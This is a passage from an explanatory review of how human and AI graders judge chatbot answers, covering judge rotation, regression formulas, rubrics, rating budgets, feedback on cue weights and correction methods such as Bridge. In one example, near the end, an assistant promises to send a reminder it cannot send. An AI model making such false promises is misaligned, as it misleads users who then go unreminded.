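$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB}$$

plus a part that depends on the choice of questions. Rotation removes $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$, the variance of the offsets. On MT-Bench, the three components for GPT-5.2's answers were 0.076, 0.339 and 0.564. Removing the middle one reduces their sum from 0.979 to 0.640, or by 35%. Across the five models tested, the reduction was 27% to 40%.

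The next table compares ways of using five scores per question. We calculated the standard deviations from these components, leaving out the effect of the choice of questions. The last column, from simulations by Zhu and colleagues, shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of GPT-5.2's score (1 to 10 scale) | Different top model |
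|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.584 | 51.3% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.049 | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.049 | 27.2% |
| Each judge scores a different answer | 0.040 | 20.0% |

Using more than one judge accounts for most of the improvement, and rotating judges adds a smaller gain at no extra cost. Some judges favoured particular models. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first, though the panel ranked it last. On MindEval, a benchmark for mental health support, using a single judge changed which model ranked first in 20% of simulations, while none of the three arrangements with several judges ever did.

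Zhu and colleagues use the average of their five judges as the standard, so these figures don't show how close the rankings are to human preferences. Rotation would not remove a bias that all five share.

### Replacing a grader with a formula

Another way to remove lapses is to fit a regression to a grader's past verdicts and use the formula to judge new cases. Judgment researchers call this *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical method of resampling data. In the lens model equation, if the unmodelled agreement, C, is zero, bootstrapping raises accuracy from $G R_e R_s$ to $G R_e$. In the earlier example, where G was 0.80, $R_e$ was 0.70 and $R_s$ was 0.90, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

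But the formula also discards any valid information that the grader noticed and the cues don't capture. C averaged 0.13 in studies where people had to find the cues themselves. At that value, the grader's accuracy would be 0.54 and the formula's gain only about 0.02. The gain disappears at a C of 0.18, and at 0.30 the grader would reach 0.60 and beat the formula.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 such formulas. On average, the formulas' correlation with the outcomes was 0.07 higher than people's (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. This fits the earlier finding that wrong weights reduce experts' accuracy more than inconsistency does.

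Gains also varied by field, from about zero in medicine and 0.02 in business to 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology. Almost all of the psychology figure comes from one study of eight students, which found gains as high as 0.73 on one of its four tasks. Formulas did worse than people in several other studies. When clinicians and students estimated IQ from profiles of Rorschach responses, formulas fitted to their judgments were 0.14 to 0.19 less accurate than they were. The formulas fitted to the 16 insurance managers' judgments were 0.08 less accurate than the managers.

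After correcting for measurement error, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate an average gain of 0.23, but this is probably too high. Their figure for medicine, 0.35, equals the formulas' corrected accuracy (0.82 × 0.92, or 0.75) minus the doctors' *uncorrected* accuracy (0.40). Subtracting the doctors' corrected accuracy (0.53) instead would give a gain of 0.22, and even this depends on the doubtful correction of G.

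A formula for grading chatbot answers needs cue values for every new response, and collecting them may take more work than asking for another verdict. A reward model trained on one annotator's verdicts avoids this problem because it learns its own features from the text.

### Criteria and separate ratings

A grader who gives only an overall score has to decide each time what to look for and how to weigh it. Written criteria can settle what to look for. If the grader then rates each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the ratings, the weighing no longer varies, and only lapses in reading the response remain. Combining the ratings also partly cancels out lapses that are unrelated to each other.

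Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether written instructions make AI judges' scores more repeatable. GPT-4o scored each response five times, with or without scoring criteria and a reference answer. The table shows the agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) and, in the last column, the correlation between the average score and human scores.

| What the judge received | Alpha, reasoning first | Alpha, score only | Correlation with people, reasoning first |
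|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.666 |
| Reference answer only | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.591 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.638 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.487 |

When GPT-4o gave only a score, criteria made its scores more repeatable. When it reasoned first, criteria hardly affected the scores' repeatability but considerably improved their correlation with human scores. In that case, the criteria and the reference answer must have helped mainly by changing what the judge rewarded or detected.

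The pattern was different on a second benchmark, made of answers that exploit judges' biases. Criteria raised GPT-4o's alpha from 0.839 to 0.865 when it reasoned before scoring, but made no difference when it gave only a score. When it gave only a score, the reference answer made it more consistent, raising alpha from 0.647 to 0.855.

Judges can be very consistent when each criterion asks about one thing and needs no outside context. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked 30 answers against such criteria five times, and its verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.983. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.746, so most of their disagreement probably came from stable differences between the judges rather than from inconsistency.

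The wording of the criteria also affects consistency. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 applied 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the weaker Qwen3 32B, five times each. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of the Claude criteria and 9% of the Qwen criteria.

Neither study included a condition without criteria, so the high repeatability they found may partly reflect easy questions. A rubric alone does not guarantee consistency. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six sources of general-purpose rubrics for choosing between two responses. Even with rubrics from the most consistent source, the preferred response changed between runs 13.9% of the time.

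*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more specific instructions also tended to make judges' scores steadier across prompt variations. However, added detail can change how strict a judge is. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, lengthening the prompt barely changed accuracy, but the share of the judges' errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell from 81.3% to 52.4%.

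The format of the verdict can also cause errors. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues where two judges debated, the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A and did not log how often this happened. A fixed output format makes unreadable verdicts less common, and logging the rest keeps them from being mistaken for real ones.

The rating scale matters too. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, scores from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 were closer to human ratings than whole numbers from 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the first two scales and 0.55 for the whole-number scales.

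Researchers have rarely run comparable tests on human annotators. Breaks and shorter sessions should reduce lapses caused by tiredness, and a team can check this by comparing repeat reliability early and late in a session. Repeated check items show whose scores contain the most lapses, though they don't prevent them. If Ana's lapses have a variance of 1 and Ben's a variance of 4, a simple average of their scores has a lapse variance of 1.25, worse than Ana's scores alone. Weighting her scores 0.8 and his 0.2 reduces it to 0.8. This also gives Ben's preferences less influence, which may be unfair if the task asks for opinions.

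### Spending a fixed budget

For an average over a whole benchmark, it's usually better to spend a fixed budget on more items than on repeats. With *n* items and *k* verdicts on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{lapse}}}{nk}$$

If the budget fixes the total number of verdicts, *nk*, the second term is the same however they are divided among items, and the first term is smallest with one verdict per item. Repeat verdicts become worthwhile when new items are expensive. If preparing an item costs eight times as much as collecting a verdict, and the variance from lapses is half the variance between items, the best number of verdicts per item is √(8 × 0.5), or 2.

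In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used professional translators' ratings of up to 15 translation systems to simulate many smaller studies, then checked whether a second study would confirm the differences found in the first. Rankings were more stable when each item was rated once than when half as many items were rated twice. Among the English–Chinese raters, the average rank correlation between two people's rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they both rated.

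How a team assigns items to raters also matters. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend having the same person rate every system's translation of a text, so that a harsh rater affects all systems equally. They also recommend dividing the work evenly among raters. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread helped most in studies that had not followed this advice.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about repeats. In its simulations, spending a fixed budget on fewer items, with as many as 100 ratings each, could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. Part of the conflict probably comes from differences in what researchers want to measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more ratings per item was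 efficient when combined with measures sensitive to how ratings are distributed. A single rating can contribute to an average, but showing whether people are divided about a response takes more than one.

Repeats are also necessary when each individual score matters, for example in choosing training data. They should go mainly to the responses whose scores vary most between runs. Suppose a judge's scores on three responses vary between runs with variances of 4, 1 and 1, and the team has 12 runs to allocate. Four runs each would give the first response's average score an error variance of 1. Eight, two and two runs would give all three averages an error variance of 0.5. With an equal split, the team would need 24 runs to bring the first average down to 0.5.

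In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) estimate these variances from a few initial runs, then assign further runs to the responses whose scores are most uncertain. In their experiments, this reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many runs. The method assumes that a judge's long-run average is the true quality of a response, so it assigns few extra runs to responses that the judge scores consistently but wrongly. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and levels of noise.

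## What corrects wrong weights?

People learn better weights from seeing how much each cue should count than from seeing the right answer to each case. AI judges follow guidance on weights unreliably, and refitting their weights outside the model often works better. Neither method helps a grader who misreads the cues, and both require someone to decide whose weights are right.

### Showing graders the target's weights

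Suppose Ben gives an answer 8 and then learns that the reference score is 5. He can't tell whether he gave polish too much credit or correctness too little. The gap may also come from something that neither cue captures. If the cues predict the reference standard with an $R_e$ of 0.70, they leave about half of its variance unexplained, so even a grader with perfect weights would often miss the reference score. A grader who adjusts after every miss can abandon good weights, as some of Brehmer's participants did on unpredictable tasks.

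*Cognitive feedback* describes the weights directly. Dhami and Olsson explain that it can cover the task (how each cue relates to the standard), the person's own policy, and the match between the two. Ben might see that he weights polish and correctness equally, while the best policy puts 25% of the weight on polish and 75% on correctness. When graders pick winners, these percentages are safer to show than raw weights, because inconsistency shrinks the fitted weights.

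Doherty and colleagues say cognitive feedback is much more effective than right answers alone for learning complex tasks with several cues. Adelman (1981) found an advantage even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, so noisy outcomes can't be the whole explanation. The content of the task in that comparison gave no hint of how the cues worked. The advantage may be smaller for people who grade text, because a cue name like "correctness" suggests how to use it.

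Most of the improvement from feedback seems to come from information about the task. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. The students returned a week later, received one of several kinds of feedback or none, and made predictions again. Those who learned how the cues related to the results did better than those who received no feedback. Students who saw only how their own predictions related to the cues did not, and adding this to the information about the task did not improve predictions further. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the result with 323 students and found that it mattered little whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs.

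A chart of Ben's own habits would therefore probably not improve his grading unless it also showed the target. Even then, he might not accept the target. The students had no reason to defend their old weights, whereas an annotator may believe that polish deserves half the credit.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

People describe their own policies poorly, so asking graders for their weights is easier than estimating them but less accurate. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1978 study of university pay in which 42 faculty members assigned salaries to profiles with 28 cues. Forty of them also stated how much each cue counted. For all 40, the fitted weights predicted their decisions on new profiles better than the stated weights did.

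People are better at recognizing their policies than at describing them. In another study, 40 accounting students rated 160 job offers, each described by 19 attributes. Eleven of the students later returned and tried to pick out their own fitted weights from those of all 40. Seven succeeded, while guessing would have averaged fewer than one success. Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognizing a face, which is hard to describe but easy to pick out of a set of pictures. A team could therefore show annotators their fitted weights and ask whether they look right, though the eleven who returned may have been unusually interested in the question.

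### A strike and a schedule of fines

Two people who disagree often have no answer key to learn from, but each can at least learn the other's policy. Balke, Hammond and Meyer tested this after a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971. Three of the original negotiators from each side re-enacted the dispute in pairs. They rated 25 possible contracts that differed in length, wage increase, the use of operators and the number of strikers to be recalled. They also stated their own weights and guessed a counterpart's.

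The negotiators' stated weights did not closely match their fitted ones. After years of bargaining together, they were also wrongly confident that they understood their counterparts. Two of the three pairs then saw graphs of the fitted policies, and all three pairs rated the contracts again and tried to agree on each one. Dhami and Olsson cite the study as evidence that such feedback can speed up conflict resolution. The evidence is weak because only one pair went without the graphs and nobody's wages were at stake in the re-enactment. The finding that experienced negotiators misjudged each other is probably more useful to a team of graders who think they already know why they disagree.

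The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) used the method to address the unequal fines for trucking companies mentioned earlier. In March 2005, investigators from every region set fines for the same cases, which varied on legal criteria such as culpability and past conduct. Facilitators fitted a policy to each investigator's fines and showed the group how differently its members weighed the criteria. The investigators had not known about these differences, and the size of their disagreement surprised them. Over several rounds of discussion and field tests, they settled on a common model. Later meetings covered other violations in the same way, such as those involving hazardous materials.

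The common model went into software called Uniform Fine Assessment. FMCSA's *Uniform Fine Assessment Version 4.0 Software* dates the software to the mid-1990s, so the meetings presumably gave an existing tool a new formula. According to FMCSA's *Uniform Fine Assessment* page, federal and state staff still use it to promote consistent penalties. Doherty and colleagues do not report how much the fines varied before and after. A formula guarantees equal fines for equal inputs, but two investigators who disagree about a company's culpability could still arrive at different fines.

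People also tend to become less consistent while retraining changes their policies, whereas software applies the new weights consistently from the first day. If a team needs human verdicts, it can have graders judge new cases, compare their verdicts with those of the agreed policy, and repeat the feedback until the two converge. Doherty and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which small groups that worked this way could outperform their most capable member. Those groups also had a facilitator and computer support, so the feedback may not fully explain the result.

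### Telling an AI judge which weights to use

The closest equivalent for an AI judge is to describe the target's weights in its instructions. Weller and Barkett tried this with 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes/no features, such as delay or access to a lawyer, and a regression on these features estimated the court's weights. Ten language models then decided the cases under three conditions: with no guidance, with a description of the court's weights that called each feature a strong, moderate or weak indicator, or with a summary of how their own earlier weights had differed from the court's.

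Without guidance, the cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark performance predicted this similarity. The description moved eight of the ten models closer to the court, but the gain was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Minimax M2.7. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.2 had also started near zero, so a poor initial match didn't guarantee a significant improvement.

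The same method achieved much less with the German bank's credit ratings. The table shows the cosine similarity for three models with reported results in both tests.

| Model | Court, no guidance | Court, told the weights | Bank, no guidance | Bank, told the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

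In the court cases, decisions were more accurate when the weights were closer, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and conditions. In the credit cases, accuracy stayed near chance whether or not the models had the bank's weights. A regression on the same cues reached 71.5% accuracy, so the cues contained usable information.

Showing models their own deviations was riskier than describing the target. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity to the court by 0.76, slightly more than the description had. But the similarity of Grok 4.1 Fast, which had matched the court almost as well as any model, fell by 0.35. In the credit test, after feedback that it had approved fewer applicants than the bank, Grok went from approving 37.5% to approving 99.5%. A judge that approves nearly everyone has no measurable policy, so Weller and Barkett left this result out of the comparison.

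The credit models did pick up part of the bank's policy. After they learned its weights, the average share of their own weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The share on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models and rose for none, although the bank's policy relied on it. The share on sex and marital status hardly changed.

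Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance to using protected attributes. They may be right, but the shares add up to a fixed total, so a large rise in one tends to lower the rest. The shares also record the size of a weight but not its direction. A model could put more weight on the length of a loan and still treat long loans as a good sign when the bank treated them as a bad one, which may be why similarity stayed so low. Weller and Barkett offer other explanations. A prompt may fail to convey knowledge that loan officers never put into words, the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, or they may be poorly suited to credit decisions.

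The models' own accounts would not have shown whether their weights had changed. Claude labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the attribute's share of its fitted weights fell from 0.15 to 0.03 after Claude learned the bank's policy. Anyone who puts target weights into a prompt should therefore refit the judge's policy afterwards to see whether it changed.

### Refitting the weights outside the judge

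A more direct method changes the formula that combines the judge's readings, without changing the judge. If a judge reads both answers to the temperature question correctly but weighs polish and correctness equally, as Ben did, a formula with Ana's weights will pick the short answer from the same readings.

Cao and colleagues did this with the JudgeProfile data. For each of the 17 datasets, they used three quarters of the labelled pairs to fit new weights on each judge's 87 attribute readings, then tested the weights on the rest. Average agreement rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

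A good part of this gain comes from one unusual dataset, RM-Bench. In its pairs, the right response was plain and the wrong one elaborate, so the longer response was right only 3.8% of the time. Refitting raised agreement there from 65% to 94%, it seems mostly because the formulas could learn to penalize length and formatting. Such weights would fail on pairs where the elaborate response is right. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. Some of that may come from ties, because the judges could call a tie, while the formula always picks a winner and every labelled pair had one.

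The method also compares well with *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on the new labels. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which four judges agreed with the reference labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
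| New weights, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| New weights, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric naming six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| New weights on the same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

New weights beat fine-tuning for all four judges with 256 labels from each dataset, but fine-tuning did better for three of them with all 35,156 training labels. This is probably because a label shows only which response should win. A fine-tuned model has to learn both what to look for and how to weigh it from a few hundred labels, while the formula has only 87 numbers to fit. With more labels, fine-tuning can learn distinctions the formula can't express, such as giving brevity more weight for a quick factual question than for an essay request.

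In a separate test on three datasets, the gains from new weights levelled off after about 128 to 256 labels. The method also needs attribute readings, and reading 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests per pair. Using only six attributes reduced this to 12 requests and kept about 70% to 87% of the improvement, but Cao and colleagues needed the full set of readings to choose the six.

A rubric takes even less work, because it needs only one prompt naming the criteria. Naming the six attributes improved all four judges, but the formula did better for three of them and about equally well for Qwen3.5 27B. A rubric leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion counts when criteria conflict. For Qwen3.5 4B, the rubric raised accuracy while moving the fitted weights slightly further from the target, so something other than closer weights must have helped. The rubric may have changed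 how the judge read the responses, but Cao and colleagues did not collect the attribute readings again to check.

Refitting the weights made some good judges worse. On JudgeBench, it lowered average agreement from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi K3's agreement from 93.5% to 80.5%. There were only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, too few for stable estimates. Kimi K3's own verdicts were also evidently more accurate than a weighted sum of its attribute readings. Replacing a person with a formula can lose information in the same way. Including the judge's original verdict as an additional cue could limit the loss, but Cao and colleagues did not do this.

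### Correcting the gap between judges and people

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, keep the judge's verdict and estimate what to add to it or subtract from it. Their method, Bridge, assumes that human ratings reflect an underlying score $Z_h$ for each response and that the AI judge's score is

$$Z_{AI} = \beta Z_h + \gamma_1x_1 + \gamma_2x_2 + \dots$$

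Each *x* is a measured feature, such as length, and each γ is how much more or less the judge rewards that feature than people do. The slope β stretches or compresses the scale. Turning the equation round gives a prediction of the human score:

$$Z_h = \frac{Z_{AI} - \gamma_1x_1 - \gamma_2x_2 - \dots}{\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and γ for length is −0.5, with length measured in standard deviations from the average. If the judge gives a score of 1.0 to a response one standard deviation longer than average, the predicted human score is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

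Nobody observes $Z_h$, so the method uses a score $Z_{AI}$, computed from the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible rating. A regression then predicts the human ratings from that score and the features, which yields β, every γ and the cut-offs between adjacent human ratings. For judges that reason before rating, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 50 runs.

The tests of Bridge covered six judges and two datasets, with 20 to 320 human labels for training. Even without features, Bridge's corrected ratings were more accurate than the judges' own and gave more realistic probabilities. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities did about as well on Chatbot Arena, but Bridge did clearly better on BigGen Bench, where people rate single responses on five levels.

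Most of the improvement came from this simple version rather than from adding features. Without features, Bridge can adjust a judge's harshness, confidence and willingness to call a tie, but not the relative weights the judge puts on polish and correctness. A team with only a few dozen labels can probably fix a difference in level, but it would probably need many more to fix wrong weights.

The features are more useful for finding out how the weights differ. In Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than people did for length and for creative, engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. The estimated gap for length ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. Bridge compares judges with people, so a judge that ignored length entirely would still show a negative gap if people rewarded it. The negative estimates therefore don't contradict the common complaint that AI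 judges favour long answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues found no statistically significant gaps on technical questions, though that sample was smaller. They also caution that the estimates are associations, so the length estimate may partly reflect thoroughness.

### Whose weights should be the target?

Every method so far moves a grader towards some standard, so the grader also picks up any faults in that standard. If people in Chatbot Arena reward length for its own sake, Bridge will add that preference to the judge's scores. Maia Polo and colleagues note that Bridge can use any reference, such as one person's verdicts or a consensus among several, so whoever runs it chooses the reference.

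Matching the German bank's decisions more closely would have partly meant reproducing discrimination. The bank's fitted policy gave about as much weight to sex and marital status as to housing or property, and only slightly less to being a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett suggest that fitted weights can help an organization adopt a policy it endorses, and can also help auditors examine a policy it should not endorse. The target for correction could be past practice, the organization's stated commitments or current law, and these may conflict.

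Leaving the protected attributes out of the regression solves only part of the problem. Suppose the bank refused more foreign workers, and foreign workers were more likely to rent their homes. A regression that omits nationality would then assign some of nationality's weight to renting. The bank would have to examine the remaining weights too, or fit the policy to repayment records instead of old decisions.

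Weller and Barkett think the models matched the court better because its standard is public and fairly stable, whereas the credit decisions mixed real signs of risk with the social judgments of their time. They predict a similar contrast elsewhere, but two organizations aren't enough to test it. As one practical goal, they propose a model that adopts an organization's legitimate policies and resists the others, though someone would still have to decide which are legitimate.

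Differences in taste may require more than one target. In one of Cao and colleagues' human cases, the annotators agreed on all three measured differences between two answers about choosing a stand mixer, yet their votes for the better answer split evenly. Averaging weights can produce a policy that suits nobody. If half of a product's users want longer answers and half want shorter ones, the average weight on length is zero, so length won't affect the judge's verdicts even though both groups care about it. Separate weights would serve both groups, and fitting them need not take many labels, since a few hundred were enough for most of the gain from refitting.

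Some disagreements that look like matters of taste depend on a fact. In another case, a user asked an assistant to "remind me in 30 minutes" to buy milk. One response said it had no concept of time and offered to help set an alarm, while the other promised the reminder. All seven people found the first more open about its limits and the second more direct, but they split 3 to 4 on which was better, and the AI judges split 10 to 11. If the assistant can't send reminders, the promise is false and the user won't be reminded. Graders need to know what the assistant can do before they are asked how much they value directness.

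### When the grader misses the cue

New weights can't make up for a cue the grader has missed. If Ben overlooks the wrong temperature, he will still pick the long answer as long as he gives polish any positive weight, however much weight he gives correctness. A negative weight on polish would get this pair right, but it would also penalize polished answers that are correct.

Results on JudgeBench show how much a judge's accuracy can depend on what it notices. Before refitting, a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, agreed with the reference labels on 50.6% of pairs, about what guessing would achieve. Refitting its weights raised agreement to 66.9%, still far below the 93.5% that Kimi K3 reached without any adjustment. With only 154 test pairs, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two judges is too large to be due to chance. The smaller judge probably couldn't recognize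 many of the right answers.

A team can find out which remedy a grader needs by supplying the missing fact. If Ben learns that 350 °F is about 177 °C and still prefers the long answer, his weights are the problem. If he changes his verdict, he had probably missed the error. The test is less clear for AI judges, because a model may be able to state a fact but not use it in its verdict, as happened when the small models compared rivers. In that case, asking the judge to work out the fact in writing before it decides may be enough.

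The right source for a missing fact depends on the cue. A calculator would settle the temperature question, and running a program's tests would expose many errors in code. A reference answer helps when a question has one right answer. Giving GPT-4o a reference answer also brought its scores closer to people's in the tests described earlier.

Grading medical or legal advice may require a specialist, who often helps most by finding errors and judging how serious they are. Specialists don't necessarily weight everything else better, and in the older studies their weights were a larger problem than their inconsistency. A team could have a chemist mark the errors in a chemistry answer, then use an agreed policy to decide how much those errors should count relative to clarity or brevity.
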